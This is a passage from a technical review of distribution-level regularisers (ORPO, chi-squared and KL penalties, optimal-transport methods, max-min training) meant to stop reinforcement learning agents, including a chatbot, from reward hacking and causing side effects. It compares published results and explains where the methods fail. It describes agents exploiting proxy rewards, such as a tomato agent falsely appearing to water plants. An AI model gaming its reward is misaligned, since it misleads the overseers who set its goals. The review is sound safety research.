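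Step 5 is sensitive to noise when the agent is close to the reference. Over the reference's visits, the exact charges always have a standard deviation of λ, because dividing by √χ² scales them up as the two distributions converge. If the distributions are almost identical, a small error in d can turn a charge into a bonus, and the noise is still about as large as λ. At λ = σ, this noise would be as large as the normal variation in the proxy reward, which may explain the glucose agent's poor result at that weight. The estimate of χ² can also be negative, although the true value never is, so the code has to handle negative estimates before taking the square root.

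Laidlaw and colleagues use two methods to keep training stable. They leave out the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the χ² divergence, which can remove the rare visits that a designer worries about. This doesn't weaken the penalty on those visits, since a lower χ² makes every penalty larger, but it makes the reported divergence too small. They also cap the discriminator's contribution to the reward, which removes the infinite penalty that χ² places on states the reference never visits. In the pandemic simulator the cap was 0.1, close to the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08, so visiting a state far outside the reference's range could lower the reward by little more than an ordinary fluctuation.

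A chatbot that gives single replies needs no discriminator, because both models can compute the probability of a reply. Let w be the new model's probability divided by the original's. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise log w + 1/w − 1 for the KL divergence and w + 1/w − 2 for the chi-squared divergence. These penalties average to the correct divergences because 1/w averages to 1 over the new model's replies, and they vary less from sample to sample than simpler estimates. For example, a reply that the new model gives half as often as the original contributes −0.69 to a plain average of log w but +0.31 to the corrected version, which is never negative.

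### How accurate the ratios are

In the glucose simulator, where the exact log-ratio was available, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output matched it well. Liu and colleagues examined the original ORPO code and found that the discriminator received too few updates per round. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training. A discriminator that outputs 0 for everything has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing.

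The loss can also be 1.4 because the agent's visits match the reference's, in which case no discriminator can do better. To distinguish this from undertraining, a designer can freeze the policy and train the discriminator for longer. If the loss falls, the discriminator was undertrained.

An undertrained discriminator weakens the regulariser at a given λ, but dividing by √χ² partly compensates. If e^d − 1 is 100 times too small everywhere, the estimate of χ² is also 100 times too small, so the penalties are only 10 times too small. This may help to explain how ORPO could still prevent reward hacking in traffic. A good value of λ therefore depends on how well the discriminator is trained, and a designer who improves the discriminator should search for λ again, including at lower values.

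Liu and colleagues increased the discriminator's training to 200 passes over the data per round in the traffic simulator, and its loss fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2 within each round. The better-trained discriminator also reduced the time that ORPO agents spent on state-action pairs that the reference never visits. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, longer training barely lowered the loss, so they stopped after 20 and 15 passes respectively. They found no unvisited pairs there, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

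A very low loss can also be a problem. On fresh samples, a loss below 0.2 is possible only if the total variation between the two distributions is above 85%. With continuous states, the distributions can differ this much for harmless reasons, for instance if the agent always drives slightly faster than the reference. The network can also memorise the samples used for training, which lowers the loss on them. A designer should therefore hold back some runs from both policies and measure the loss on those.

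Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the average error of the estimated ratio. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as many samples. But the average is weighted by how often the reference visits each place, so it can be small even when the estimate misses a side effect somewhere the reference rarely goes. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time in the flower bed and the reference spends 0.001%. The true ratio is 1,000, but if the discriminator estimates a ratio of 1, the average error rises by only about 0.01.

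Their own max-min objective also requires an estimate of the square of the average proxy reward. Squaring the average from a single batch overestimates it on average, because random errors in either direction become positive when squared. They therefore collect two independent batches and multiply their averages.

### Test functions as extra reward

Abdullah and colleagues estimate the Wasserstein distance between the features of the agent's runs, x, and a target distribution of features, y. The cost c(x, y) is the distance between two sets of features.

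Finding an exact optimal transport plan is slow, and there may be more than one. Abdullah and colleagues therefore use entropy-smoothed transport, which spreads mass over more pairs but is slightly less accurate. The smoothed problem has only one optimal plan, and a program can approach it one sample at a time.

The method never computes the plan itself. It uses an equivalent problem, which is easiest to picture as a haulage firm setting its prices. The firm charges u(x) to collect a unit of mass at x and v(y) to deliver it at y. Customers refuse to pay more than c(x, y) in total, since they could move the mass themselves for that amount. The most the firm can earn turns out to equal the lowest possible transport cost. With smoothing, the prices can exceed c(x, y) slightly, but at a steep penalty, and the firm maximises the average of

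u(x) + v(y) − ε exp( (u(x) + v(y) − c(x, y)) / ε )

where ε sets the amount of smoothing. The paper calls u and v test functions. A high u(x) marks a run that would be expensive to move to the target. For each run, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the current policy once and compute the features x.
2. Draw features y from the target distribution.
3. Compute Z = exp((u(x) + v(y) − c(x, y))/ε), which is above 1 if the prices are higher than the direct cost.
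4. Update the policy as if the run's return had been R − λ(u(x) − εZ).
5. Raise u around x and v around y if Z is below 1, and lower them if Z is above 1. These changes get smaller as training goes on.

The paper writes +λ in step 4 and uses a negative λ for attraction. Under attraction, the policy update lowers the estimated distance and the test function update raises it, so the two work against each other like the agent and discriminator in ORPO.

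If the target is a single run, as in the paper's grid experiment, only one transport plan is possible because all the mass has to move to that run. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance from that run. This average is linear in the distribution of runs, so a fixed penalty for each run's distance from the target would have the same effect without test functions. Test functions become useful when the target contains several different runs.

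If the smoothing strength ε is much larger than the typical cost, the plan pairs runs almost at random and loses the information about which runs are close. If ε is very small, the exponential becomes unstable. For example, when ε = 0.01, prices that are too high by 0.1 give Z = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Abdullah and colleagues used this ε in their test with two goals, and reduced the noise by using 100 runs of each policy for every update.

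The algorithm scores each run as a whole. If the robot spends one step of a run in the flower bed, the penalty applies to all its moves in that run, and the policy update needs many runs to single out the harmful move. ORPO computes a separate penalty for each step, so it can learn which moves are harmful with less data.

### Transport costs in Q-learning

Shahrooei and Baheri add transport to Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated Q value for each state and action. After each move from s to s′, their update is

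Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + β C(s, s′) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′, α is the learning rate and β is the weight on the transport term. C(s, s′) = κ(s, s′) × d(s, s′), where κ(s, s′) is the amount of time that the transport plan moves from s to s′ and d is the squared straight-line distance. The procedure is:

1. Start with every Q value at zero and no transport term.
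2. Run an episode, usually taking the action with the highest Q value and sometimes a random one.
3. Update the table after each move, then set C(s, s′) to zero so that repeating the move in the same episode has no further effect.
4. After the episode, compute the new policy's stationary distribution, which is its long-run share of time in each state.
5. Find the cheapest plan for turning that distribution into the target, and use it to set C for the next episode.

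The plus sign in front of βC(s, s′) is surprising because the aim is to reduce the transport cost, and Baheri's original proposal subtracted that cost from the return. But it doesn't seem to be a misprint, because Shahrooei and Baheri explain their agent's higher returns by noting that the added term is never negative.

For example, suppose the agent spends 5% of its time on a square beside an obstacle, where the target allows 2%, and 1% on the open square next to it, where the target has 4%. The plan moves 3% of the agent's time from the first square to the second. The squares are a distance of 1 apart, so C = 0.03. With a plus sign, the agent gets a bonus of 0.03β for stepping away from the obstacle, which brings it closer to the target. With a minus sign, it would be penalised 0.03β for that step and not penalised for staying beside the obstacle. A programmer who mistook the plus sign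 for an error and changed it to a minus would therefore push the agent away from the target.

The total cost and the cost of a single move need opposite signs because the total is high when the agent spends its time in the wrong places, while a high C(s, s′) identifies a move that would help to fix this. For a penalty subtracted at each step, a designer should use the price u(s) of the agent's current state, which many transport solvers can return along with the plan. In the example, the price is 1 higher beside the obstacle than on the open square, so subtracting it gives the agent a reason to move. This price is also the slope of the Wasserstein distance, so it plays the same role as the log-ratio in the KL penalty.

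Even with the plus sign, the update is only a rule of thumb. The agent gets the bonus for making the move, not for spending less time beside the obstacle, so it could collect the bonus and then go back. The plan may also shift time to a square that the agent cannot reach in one step, and then no single move earns that bonus. Using squared distance reduces this problem somewhat, because it penalises one long shift more than several short ones.

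The method is also hard to scale. The 15-by-15 grid has 225 squares, so each plan has 225², or about 51,000, entries, and the program recomputes it after each of 500 episodes. A 100-by-100 grid would need 100 million entries. Shahrooei and Baheri acknowledge that this may restrict the method in larger state spaces and suggest looking for approximations. Step 4 adds more computation because it requires the stationary distribution, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't use. The program can calculate this distribution in a small, known grid, but elsewhere it would have to estimate it from extra runs.

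### When the estimate stops being useful

If the agent and the reference visit entirely different states, a discriminator can separate them perfectly. Zhu and colleagues point out that it may then saturate and provide almost no guidance. Suppose an untrained robot wanders around a far corner of the courtyard. The discriminator's output rises to the cap for every square there, so a step towards the detour is penalised as much as a step away from it. A designer can recognise this when the discriminator's loss is close to zero and nearly all the penalties are at the cap. Starting from a copy of the reference policy avoids the problem at first, and Laidlaw and colleagues did this in the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, mainly to speed up learning. Transport-based methods still give the robot a direction because the penalty falls as it gets closer to the detour.

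Estimates also go out of date. ORPO's penalties are based on the policy that collected the latest batch, so a large update can make them wrong. In the earlier KL example, the robot spends 10% of its time in the flower bed and receives an extra penalty of 1.69λ for each step there. If λ is large and the robot fully adapts to this penalty, it will leave the bed completely. In the next round, the reference visits the bed and the robot doesn't, so the regulariser gives a bonus for going back. A divergence that swings up and down between rounds is a sign of this. Smaller policy updates help, as does training the discriminator more in each round. The other two algorithms keep old information for longer. The test functions of Abdullah and colleagues are sums over all earlier runs, including those of policies the agent has since abandoned, and a Q value keeps the effect of an old transport plan until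 the agent tries that action again.

The ratio is hard to estimate in rare states even when the discriminator is up to date. Laidlaw and colleagues used batches of 3,860 steps in the pandemic simulator. Such a batch usually contains no visits to a state where the reference spends 0.01% of its time. If the agent visits that state 20 times in the same batch, the true ratio is about 50, but without any reference visits in the sample, the discriminator's output can keep rising for as long as training continues. The penalty then depends on the number of training passes and on the cap. Larger batches help, and so does keeping the reference's visits from earlier rounds, which remain valid because the reference policy does not change.

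For states that neither policy has visited, the discriminator's output is a guess based on similar states. The guess may be good if the flower bed looks very different from the paving, but the network could also output the same value as for ordinary ground, and the program would then apply no penalty to the first visit. The program can correct this only after the robot has driven into the bed and the visit has entered a batch. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real courtyard the robot will already have crushed the flowers.

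## Testing whether side effects fell

A regulariser that works as designed makes the agent diverge less from the reference, but it may still not reduce damage. The reference may be poor, the measure may miss the damage, or training may go wrong. In the courtyard, a gardener could check by counting crushed flowers after each run. Most published studies have measured something less direct.

### What a fair test needs

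The measure of harm should be something the agent did not train on. Suppose a designer penalises a robot for time spent in the area marked as the flower bed, then reports that it spends little time there. This shows only that training worked. If somebody marked the wrong squares, the robot may still be crushing flowers, and the designer would have to count the flowers to find out.

An unregularised agent shows how much damage there was to prevent, and the reference policy shows whether training was worthwhile. A robot that tramples no flowers but still takes 14 steps is no better than the careful robot it copied. The test also has to report performance on the task, because a robot can avoid crushing flowers by never leaving the gate. It also helps to compare against a simpler remedy, such as an action-level regulariser or an ordinary penalty, tuned just as carefully.

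Training is noisy, so a test needs several seeds at each weight λ. A designer can't see the hidden damage when choosing λ, so a fair test needs a rule for choosing it that doesn't use the harm measure, and new agents trained at the chosen weight with fresh seeds. Reporting the best of many weights makes a method look better than it is, and trying more weights increases this bias.

Detecting rare damage takes many runs. If a robot completes 300 runs without crossing the bed, the designer can be 95% confident only that it crosses the bed in fewer than about 1% of runs. A courier company making 10,000 deliveries a day could still have close to 100 crossings a day.

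### Results for the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues applied KL and chi-squared penalties to actions, to states and to state-action pairs. In the four environments other than the chatbot, they tried seven weights for each chi-squared penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, with five seeds per weight, or about 300 agents per environment. The table shows the median true reward at the best weight for each method, with traffic and glucose in thousands. The regularised agents trained only on the proxy reward, so the true reward is an independent measure.

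| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
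| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The unregularised agents did much worse than the reference in every environment. At their best weights, all the distribution-level regularisers prevented this and also improved on the reference. The glucose results are the strongest evidence for comparing distributions. There, the best distribution-level agent closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward, while neither action-level regulariser improved on the reference at any weight. In the pandemic simulator, the best agent closed only 21% of the equivalent gap.

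The traffic experiment is weaker evidence than the on-ramp example might suggest, because action-level regularisers with a well-chosen weight also stopped the cars from blocking the ramp. They closed about 70% of the gap, compared with 84% for the best distribution-level regulariser. Comparing states alone under the chi-squared divergence barely improved on the reference. The regularisers differed more in how many weights worked. The chi-squared penalty beat the reference at four of its seven weights when it compared state-action pairs, at two when it compared actions, and at one when it compared states.

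Chi-squared did much better than KL in the tomato game, and slightly better on state-action pairs elsewhere. KL did better on states in the traffic and pandemic environments, although its best result was selected from about twice as many weights. In the chatbot experiment, where action-level and distribution-level penalties are equivalent, the starting model scored 16.37 and the model trained without regularisation scored 9.16. The best chi-squared penalty raised the score to 16.94 and the best KL penalty to 16.81.

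The median over five seeds can be good even when two of them fail. For the KL penalty on states in traffic, the median was a good −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation was 22.6 thousand, about what one hacking seed out of five would produce. For state-action pairs at λ = 0.1σ, the standard deviation was about 30 thousand, roughly what two hacking seeds would produce. Safety tests of a regulariser should therefore report the worst seed as well as the median.

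In the tomato game, the agent trained on the true reward scored lower than the best regularised agents, so its score is not a real upper limit. The game also shows that a weak regulariser can be worse than none. At the two weakest chi-squared weights, the agents with a penalty on state-action pairs scored only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 2.35 for the agent with no regulariser.

All these figures are for the weight that gave the best true reward. They show that a good weight existed in each environment, but not that a designer without access to the true reward would have found it.

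### A higher true reward can hide a side effect

Most of this evidence concerns reward hacking rather than side effects. The hacking agents in the glucose simulator and the tomato game fail at their task, leaving the patient unwell or the tomatoes dry. The courtyard robot completes its task but does damage elsewhere.

The pandemic simulator is the closest match to the courtyard, because its proxy reward covers infections and the severity of lockdowns but omits the political cost of certain decisions. Liu and colleagues reran this environment and reported both rewards. The true reward equals the proxy reward plus the political term, so subtracting the proxy reward from the true reward isolates the side effect:

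| | Proxy reward | True reward | Political term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0 |
| ORPO | −10.61 | −12.84 | −2.23 |
| ORPO with a better-trained discriminator | −11.06 | −11.06 | 0 |
| Max-min | −11.01 | −11.01 | 0 |
| Linear max-min | −5.93 | −9.90 | −3.97 |

Linear max-min is a variant of the method that accounts only for reward functions built from a list of known features, here those in the proxy reward. It produced the highest true reward despite having the largest side effect, because its gain of 6.08 on the proxy reward outweighed 3.97 of political damage that the reference never caused. Ranking the agents by true reward alone would therefore favour the one that did the most political damage.

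Political cost was not on the variant's list of features, so training did not prepare the agent for it. The agent's worst case was 0.65 above the reference when Liu and colleagues computed it using only the proxy's features, but 0.17 below when they added the political feature. Max-min training without a list of features had a worst case of −1.11 in both tests.

ORPO gained 1.40 on the proxy reward but lost 2.23 in political cost, ending below the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement in the same simulator, so the method's benefit there seems to depend on details of the setup. Training the discriminator for longer removed the political cost.

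The reference had no political cost, so the regularised agents could at best match it. Those that did incur a political cost apparently reached situations that the reference never did. Yet Liu and colleagues found no state-action pairs in this environment that the reference had left unvisited, which suggests that the discriminator missed such pairs, as Liu and colleagues had feared it would.

The same subtraction gives a better result in the tomato game. The reference's random moves sometimes take it to the sprinkler, where it collects 0.41 of undeserved reward. The ORPO and max-min agents collect none.

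### Worst-case returns

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well each agent would do under the worst reward function for that agent with the assumed correlation to the proxy. They used five seeds, and the reference policy scores 0 on their scale.

| | ORPO | ORPO with a better-trained discriminator | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
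| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | −1.8 | not tested | −0.1 |

Max-min training has a far better worst case than ORPO in most environments, but it is designed to improve the worst case, so this is not an independent test. Results on the true reward, which neither method used in training, were mixed. ORPO did better in traffic (−666 against −750), in the tomato game (9.10 against 8.24) and slightly better with the chatbot, while max-min did better in the pandemic simulator and slightly better in the glucose environment.

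Every number in the table is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference, though many did in practice. The max-min agents also did worse on their own objective than if they had copied the reference, which would have scored 0.

The table also leaves out the behaviour most relevant to side effects. Liu and colleagues exclude runs that reach state-action pairs the reference never visited, because the worst reward there has no lower limit, and report the share of time spent in such pairs separately. In the tomato game, this share was 0.025% for ORPO, 0.003% for ORPO with the better-trained discriminator, and 0.001% for max-min. The full worst case is the figure in the table minus this share times the largest possible damage. Max-min therefore overtakes the better-trained ORPO only if the worst unvisited pair does more than about 13,500 units of damage, on a scale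 where ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Damage that large is implausible for a courtyard robot, but perhaps not for a trading system that could crash a market.

In traffic, the max-min agent spent no time in unvisited pairs in any of 200 sampled runs. By the earlier arithmetic, this result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with the agent entering such pairs in up to about 1.5% of runs.

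Another of their tests is closer to what a designer needs, because it doesn't depend on a single extreme reward function. They chose several levels of correlation with the proxy, drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each level, and scored every trained policy under each set. Across a wide range of correlations, in both the traffic and pandemic environments, max-min agents had the highest average score and the smallest variation. The features included those of the true reward, so the test can detect damage only if someone has thought of a feature for it.

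The tomato game experiment used 20 noisy copies of the proxy reward instead. Max-min again had the highest average, and ORPO did worse with the better-trained discriminator than with the original one.

### Damage that the designer had already specified

Shahrooei and Baheri compared their transport-based Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning on the 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. Over 500 episodes and five seeds, their agent hit obstacles 30% less often and settled on a stable policy about 150 episodes sooner.

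We can learn little from this about damage that the reward doesn't penalise, because both agents already lost 10 points for hitting an obstacle, against 1 point for an ordinary move. An ordinary Q-learning agent will learn to avoid the obstacles from that penalty alone. The count covers all of training, so much of the 30% may come from learning faster. The transport method also had extra information, since its target distribution encoded where the obstacles were.

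The returns are not comparable either, because the transport agent's returns include the added term, which is never negative. A transport agent that behaved exactly like the ordinary one would score at least as high. A better test would remove the penalty for hitting obstacles, keep the target distribution, and count collisions after training at several values of the weight β. It would also include an agent with an ordinary penalty for being next to an obstacle, to check whether transport has any benefit beyond the map itself.

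Qin and colleagues ran a wider set of experiments with their density limits, using ten trials for each method. One was the electric-vehicle task, where they measured the density of vehicles over 2,000 episodes. In another, an agent had to keep a motor at a changing target speed while rarely letting it get hot. In a third, a drone had to spray five parts of a field with different amounts of pesticide. They also used standard benchmarks, such as one where an agent collects apples while limiting its chance of picking up bombs. Their method generally earned more reward than three established algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning while keeping to the limits. With their method, the drone sprayed the right amount of pesticide on the largest share of the field and took the fewest steps.

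These experiments are good evidence that an agent can respect limits on where it spends its time. But the researchers measured the same quantities they had told the agents to control. For example, they limited the time the motor spent at high temperatures and then reported that time, not wear on the motor. This may be enough for a designer who knows which states do damage, but it doesn't show what happens to damage that nobody specified.

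*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured side effects more directly. It used SafeLife, a set of tasks set in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live and die by simple rules. SafeLife scores an agent's disruption of existing patterns separately from its success at the task. A reference agent learned to avoid side effects, and the main agent received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from the reference agent's. This worked about as well as side-effect penalties designed for each task, and the reference agent could be reused on new tasks without further training. However, the regulariser was action-level, and the reference agent had learned to avoid the same kind of damage that the test measured. SafeLife would also suit a distribution-level regulariser whose reference agent had not trained on the side-effect score.

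### When no weight works

Tuning λ can only help if a suitable value exists. Suppose the courtyard has the harmless 11-step route over bare paving as well as the 10-step route through the flowers and the reference's 14-step detour. The designer wants the paving route to score highest. If the paving and flower routes are equally far from the reference, no λ can achieve this, because the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount and the flower route stays one point ahead.

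Now suppose the paving route has a divergence of 0.5 from the reference and the flower route a divergence of 1. The paving route scores −11 − 0.5λ, which is higher than the reference's −14 if λ is below 6 and higher than the flower route's −10 − λ if λ is above 2. The paving route therefore scores highest for any weight λ between 2 and 6.

In general, let J be a policy's return on the observed reward and D its divergence from the reference. If the hacking policy has the highest return and the desired policy the next highest, λ has to satisfy

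(J_hack − J_desired) / (D_hack − D_desired) < λ < (J_desired − J_ref) / D_desired

The lower limit makes the desired policy beat the hacking one, and the upper limit makes it beat the reference. If the hacking policy is no farther from the reference than the desired policy is, it wins at every λ. Otherwise, rearranging the two limits shows that a suitable weight exists exactly when

(J_desired − J_ref) / D_desired > (J_hack − J_ref) / D_hack

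The desired policy has to gain more reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. In the courtyard example, the desired policy gains 3/0.5 = 6 and the hacking policy, which takes the flower route, gains 4/1 = 4.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) checked whether such a weight exists in four small grid environments, training three policies for each of ten seeds. The Frozen policy, which served as the reference, learned in a safe version of the environment where the reward could not be hacked, and then stopped learning. The Hacking policy trained on the observed reward in the full environment, and the Oracle policy trained on the true reward.

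They then made all three policies partly random, either by giving actions with higher Q values more probability (softmax) or by choosing a random action 5% of the time (ε-greedy). From 1,000 runs of each policy, they estimated the returns and the visitation distributions. The table shows the share of seeds for which some λ ranked Oracle above both other policies:

| | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
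|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Outside the Absent Supervisor environment, a suitable weight λ existed for at most 60% of seeds and often for none. These figures favour the regulariser because each seed could use a different λ.

The pattern fits the condition on reward per unit of divergence. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns 1 point per step for each diamond in the goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Pressing a switch makes each rock worth 10 points instead. This hack earns so much reward that a regulariser strong enough to prevent it also prevents useful changes. In Absent Supervisor, the hack only shortens the agent's route, by crossing a forbidden square when nobody is watching, so it gains much less.

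Side effects may often resemble the shortcut more than the switch. The robot that tramples the flowers saves four steps, and an office agent that deletes a record instead of archiving it may save a few seconds. When the harmful policy gains so little, a suitable weight can exist even if that policy's divergence is only slightly larger than the desired policy's. None of the four environments was designed to measure this kind of damage, so the percentages are evidence about reward hacking, not about how often the method fails to prevent side effects.

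The test is also limited as evidence about training, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and did not train any agent with the regulariser. Training can produce many other policies, including partial improvements. With a KL penalty, if the reference covers the relevant states, a small enough change towards Oracle always improves the regularised objective, because the penalty at first grows only with the square of the change. An agent could therefore improve on Frozen even if Oracle ranks below Frozen. But an agent trained with a weight that places Oracle above Hacking may still hack occasionally, so passing the test doesn't guarantee a good result.

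The results also depend heavily on how the researchers made the policies random. Switching from softmax to ε-greedy raised the share for √χ² from 0% to 60% in Box Moving, where the agent can hack the reward by repeatedly pressing a button worth 5 points, but lowered it from 100% to 40% in Absent Supervisor. Sampling could also matter. If Oracle visits a state that never appears in 1,000 runs of Frozen, a simple estimate of either divergence is infinite, and no weight passes unless the program corrects for this.

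Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, their program predicts how the agent would behave after learning from it and after ignoring it. The program scores both policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Across the four grids and three simulated robots, agents with this safeguard performed about as well as Oracle.

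The safeguard doesn't require a reference policy, but it needs some initial data without hacking. In the grids, these data came from the same safe versions that produced Frozen. A simpler baseline, which freezes the learned reward model after this initial training and then continues to train the agent, matched Oracle in five of the seven tasks. A test of a distribution-level regulariser could include this baseline whenever hack-free data are available.

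### Two verdicts on the tomato world

Both groups used a tomato-watering grid from the same collection of safety environments. When the agent stands on one particular spot in the grid, every tomato appears to be watered. Laidlaw and colleagues used a chi-squared penalty and raised the true reward from the reference policy's 5.86 to 9.17. Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable penalty weight for at most 30% of seeds with √χ² and for none with KL.

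Their reference policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues used a good policy with 10% random actions added, so an agent can improve on it just by making fewer random moves. The agent then waters more tomatoes while spending its time in mostly the same places, so it gains a lot of reward with little divergence.

Opryshko's Frozen policy was trained in a version of the environment without the deceptive spot, then moved to the full one. Frozen, Oracle and Hacking all acted with the same kind of added randomness, so Oracle could not gain an advantage by acting less randomly. Any improvement had to come from a better way of watering, which may require more divergence for each unit of reward.

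The groups also asked different questions, so their results can both be correct. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents at many weights and reported the best result, which shows that training can find a good policy near a favourable reference. Opryshko and colleagues asked whether one particular good policy would outrank one particular bad one. For a designer, Frozen is the more realistic reference because it needs a safe practice environment rather than the true reward.

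A third set of results suggests that even a favourable reference is not enough. Liu and colleagues ran ORPO in the tomato game at nine weights between about 0.4σ and σ, and the true reward was between 0.11 and 0.84. Laidlaw and colleagues had obtained about 8 to 8.6 at 0.5σ and σ, and saw scores as low as Liu's only at weights of 0.02σ and below. Liu's ORPO agent scored 9.10 in a separate comparison of methods, so the code could produce a good policy. One possible explanation is that the discriminator was less accurate in the nine-weight runs, which would make the same λ act like a much smaller one.

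To help settle the disagreement, someone could train ORPO agents in Opryshko's grid, once with Frozen as the reference and once with a noisy copy of Oracle. If only the noisy copy leads to good policies, the success in the tomato game came mainly from a reference that already contained the solution.

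## What penalties and time limits do to the regulariser

Results like these also depend on when an episode ends and on the penalty for running out of time. Abdullah and colleagues varied the time limit in their grid of hills, which an agent crosses from one corner to the opposite one. Each move deducts 1 point plus the height of the square the agent enters. The best route takes 15 moves over flat ground and scores −15. An episode ended when the agent arrived or reached the time limit of 30, 40 or 50 steps, and an agent that ran out of time received a penalty. For each limit, they trained five agents with attraction to the best route and five without a regulariser, for 12,000 episodes each. The attracted agents generally earned higher returns and often found the best route or one close to it. The others took longer or never found it.

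This experiment tests faster learning, not safety, since the reward already accounted for every hill. The attraction was also weak. If the distance between two runs is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of time, it can't exceed 2, so at the weight of 1 that Abdullah and colleagues used, the regulariser could change a run's score by at most 2 points. That may be enough to guide an agent that is still wandering, but a time-out penalty of 10 points would easily outweigh it.

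### The courtyard with a time limit

Suppose that the regulariser costs the courtyard robot 6 points for a run through the flower bed and nothing for any other difference. The direct route then scores −10 − 6 = −16. The scores of the alternatives depend on the time limit and on the penalty for running out of time:

| Time limit | Time-out penalty | Through the bed | Detour | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
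| 20 steps | 50 | −16 | −14 | −70 |
| 12 steps | 50 | −16 | −62 | −62 |
| 12 steps | 0 | −16 | −12 | −12 |

With a 20-step limit, the robot takes the detour. With a 12-step limit, the detour no longer fits, and the robot tramples the flowers to avoid the time-out penalty. If the designer removes that penalty, the robot does best by standing still until the episode ends. (Setting off on the detour and never arriving scores the same.)

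Under the longer limit, any charge above 4 for entering the bed keeps the robot out, as before. Under the shorter limit with the penalty, the charge has to exceed 52. Even then the robot delivers nothing, because the route that avoids the bed takes 14 steps and the limit is 12. A weight tuned under one limit can therefore fail completely under another.

The time limit can push the robot onto the harmful route even when the safe route normally fits. Suppose the limit is 15 steps, the time-out penalty is 50, and passers-by delay the robot by two steps in 10% of runs. A delayed robot on the detour runs out of time, so the detour scores −19.1 on average. The direct route scores −16.2, so the robot tramples the flowers in every run to avoid an occasional late delivery. Raising the limit by one step would bring the detour's average score back up to −14.2.

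Changing the time limit also changes the distribution that the regulariser measures. Suppose the designer records every run for the full time limit, with the robot resting at the far gate once it arrives. A single step in the bed is then 5% of a 20-step record but 1% of a 100-step record. The earlier toy regulariser squares this share, so limiting the robot to crossing the bed in half of its runs requires a λ of 1,600 for the 20-step record and 40,000 for the 100-step record.

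Shortening the episodes also changes where the reference policy spends its time. If the reference is a careful robot that needs 14 steps to reach the gate, it never gets there in a 12-step episode. Under the KL and chi-squared divergences, the new robot would then receive an infinite penalty for reaching the gate. A designer who shortens the episodes should check that the reference policy can still finish the task.

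### What an average over episodes hides

Most distribution-level regularisers average the agent's visits over all episodes, which can look harmless even if every episode does damage. With γ = 0.99, a robot that enters the flower bed only at step 50 of every episode spends 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, of its discounted time there. A 1% limit on the bed's share of discounted time would allow this.

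A limit on the bed's share p does also limit how many episodes do damage:

fraction of episodes that enter the bed by step T ≤ p / ((1 − γ)γᵀ)

This holds because an episode that enters the bed by step T spends at least (1 − γ)γᵀ of its discounted time there. But the limit on p must be very strict. To ensure that at most 1% of episodes enter the bed in the first 50 steps, the designer must keep p below about 0.006%.

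The average also hides how the time is spread over episodes. If every patient with diabetes spends 1% of the day with dangerously low blood sugar, the visitation distribution is the same as if one patient in 100 spent the whole day that way, which is probably much worse. For flowers that die at the first step, spreading the time over many episodes is worse than concentrating it in a few.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that whenever γ is below 1, any policy, even one that depends on the step count or the past, has the same visitation distribution as some policy that depends only on the current state. In their example, an agent in a single state can either continue or stop. One policy always stops after a fixed number of steps. A memoryless policy with the same visitation distribution stops at random, so its episodes vary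 in length.

Suppose a trusted timer always switches off a running sprinkler at the tenth step. With γ = 0.99, the memoryless policy with the same visitation distribution switches it off with a probability of 9.6% at each step. If the bed floods when the sprinkler runs for more than 20 steps, the memoryless policy floods it in about 13% of episodes and the timer never does. A regulariser that compares their visitation distributions gives a difference of zero.

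### Training for single episodes

A designer may care about what happens in each episode but train on the average. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, examine when this makes a difference. They compare applying an objective to the average distribution with applying the same objective to each episode's own shares of time and then averaging the results.

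For an ordinary reward, the two give the same answer because return is linear in the distribution. A limit on the expected time in a region also carries over, although it still limits only the expectation and guarantees nothing about any one run. KL divergence from an expert and distance to an expert's distribution don't carry over. For any convex measure D, Jensen's inequality gives

D(average distribution) ≤ average of D(each episode's distribution)

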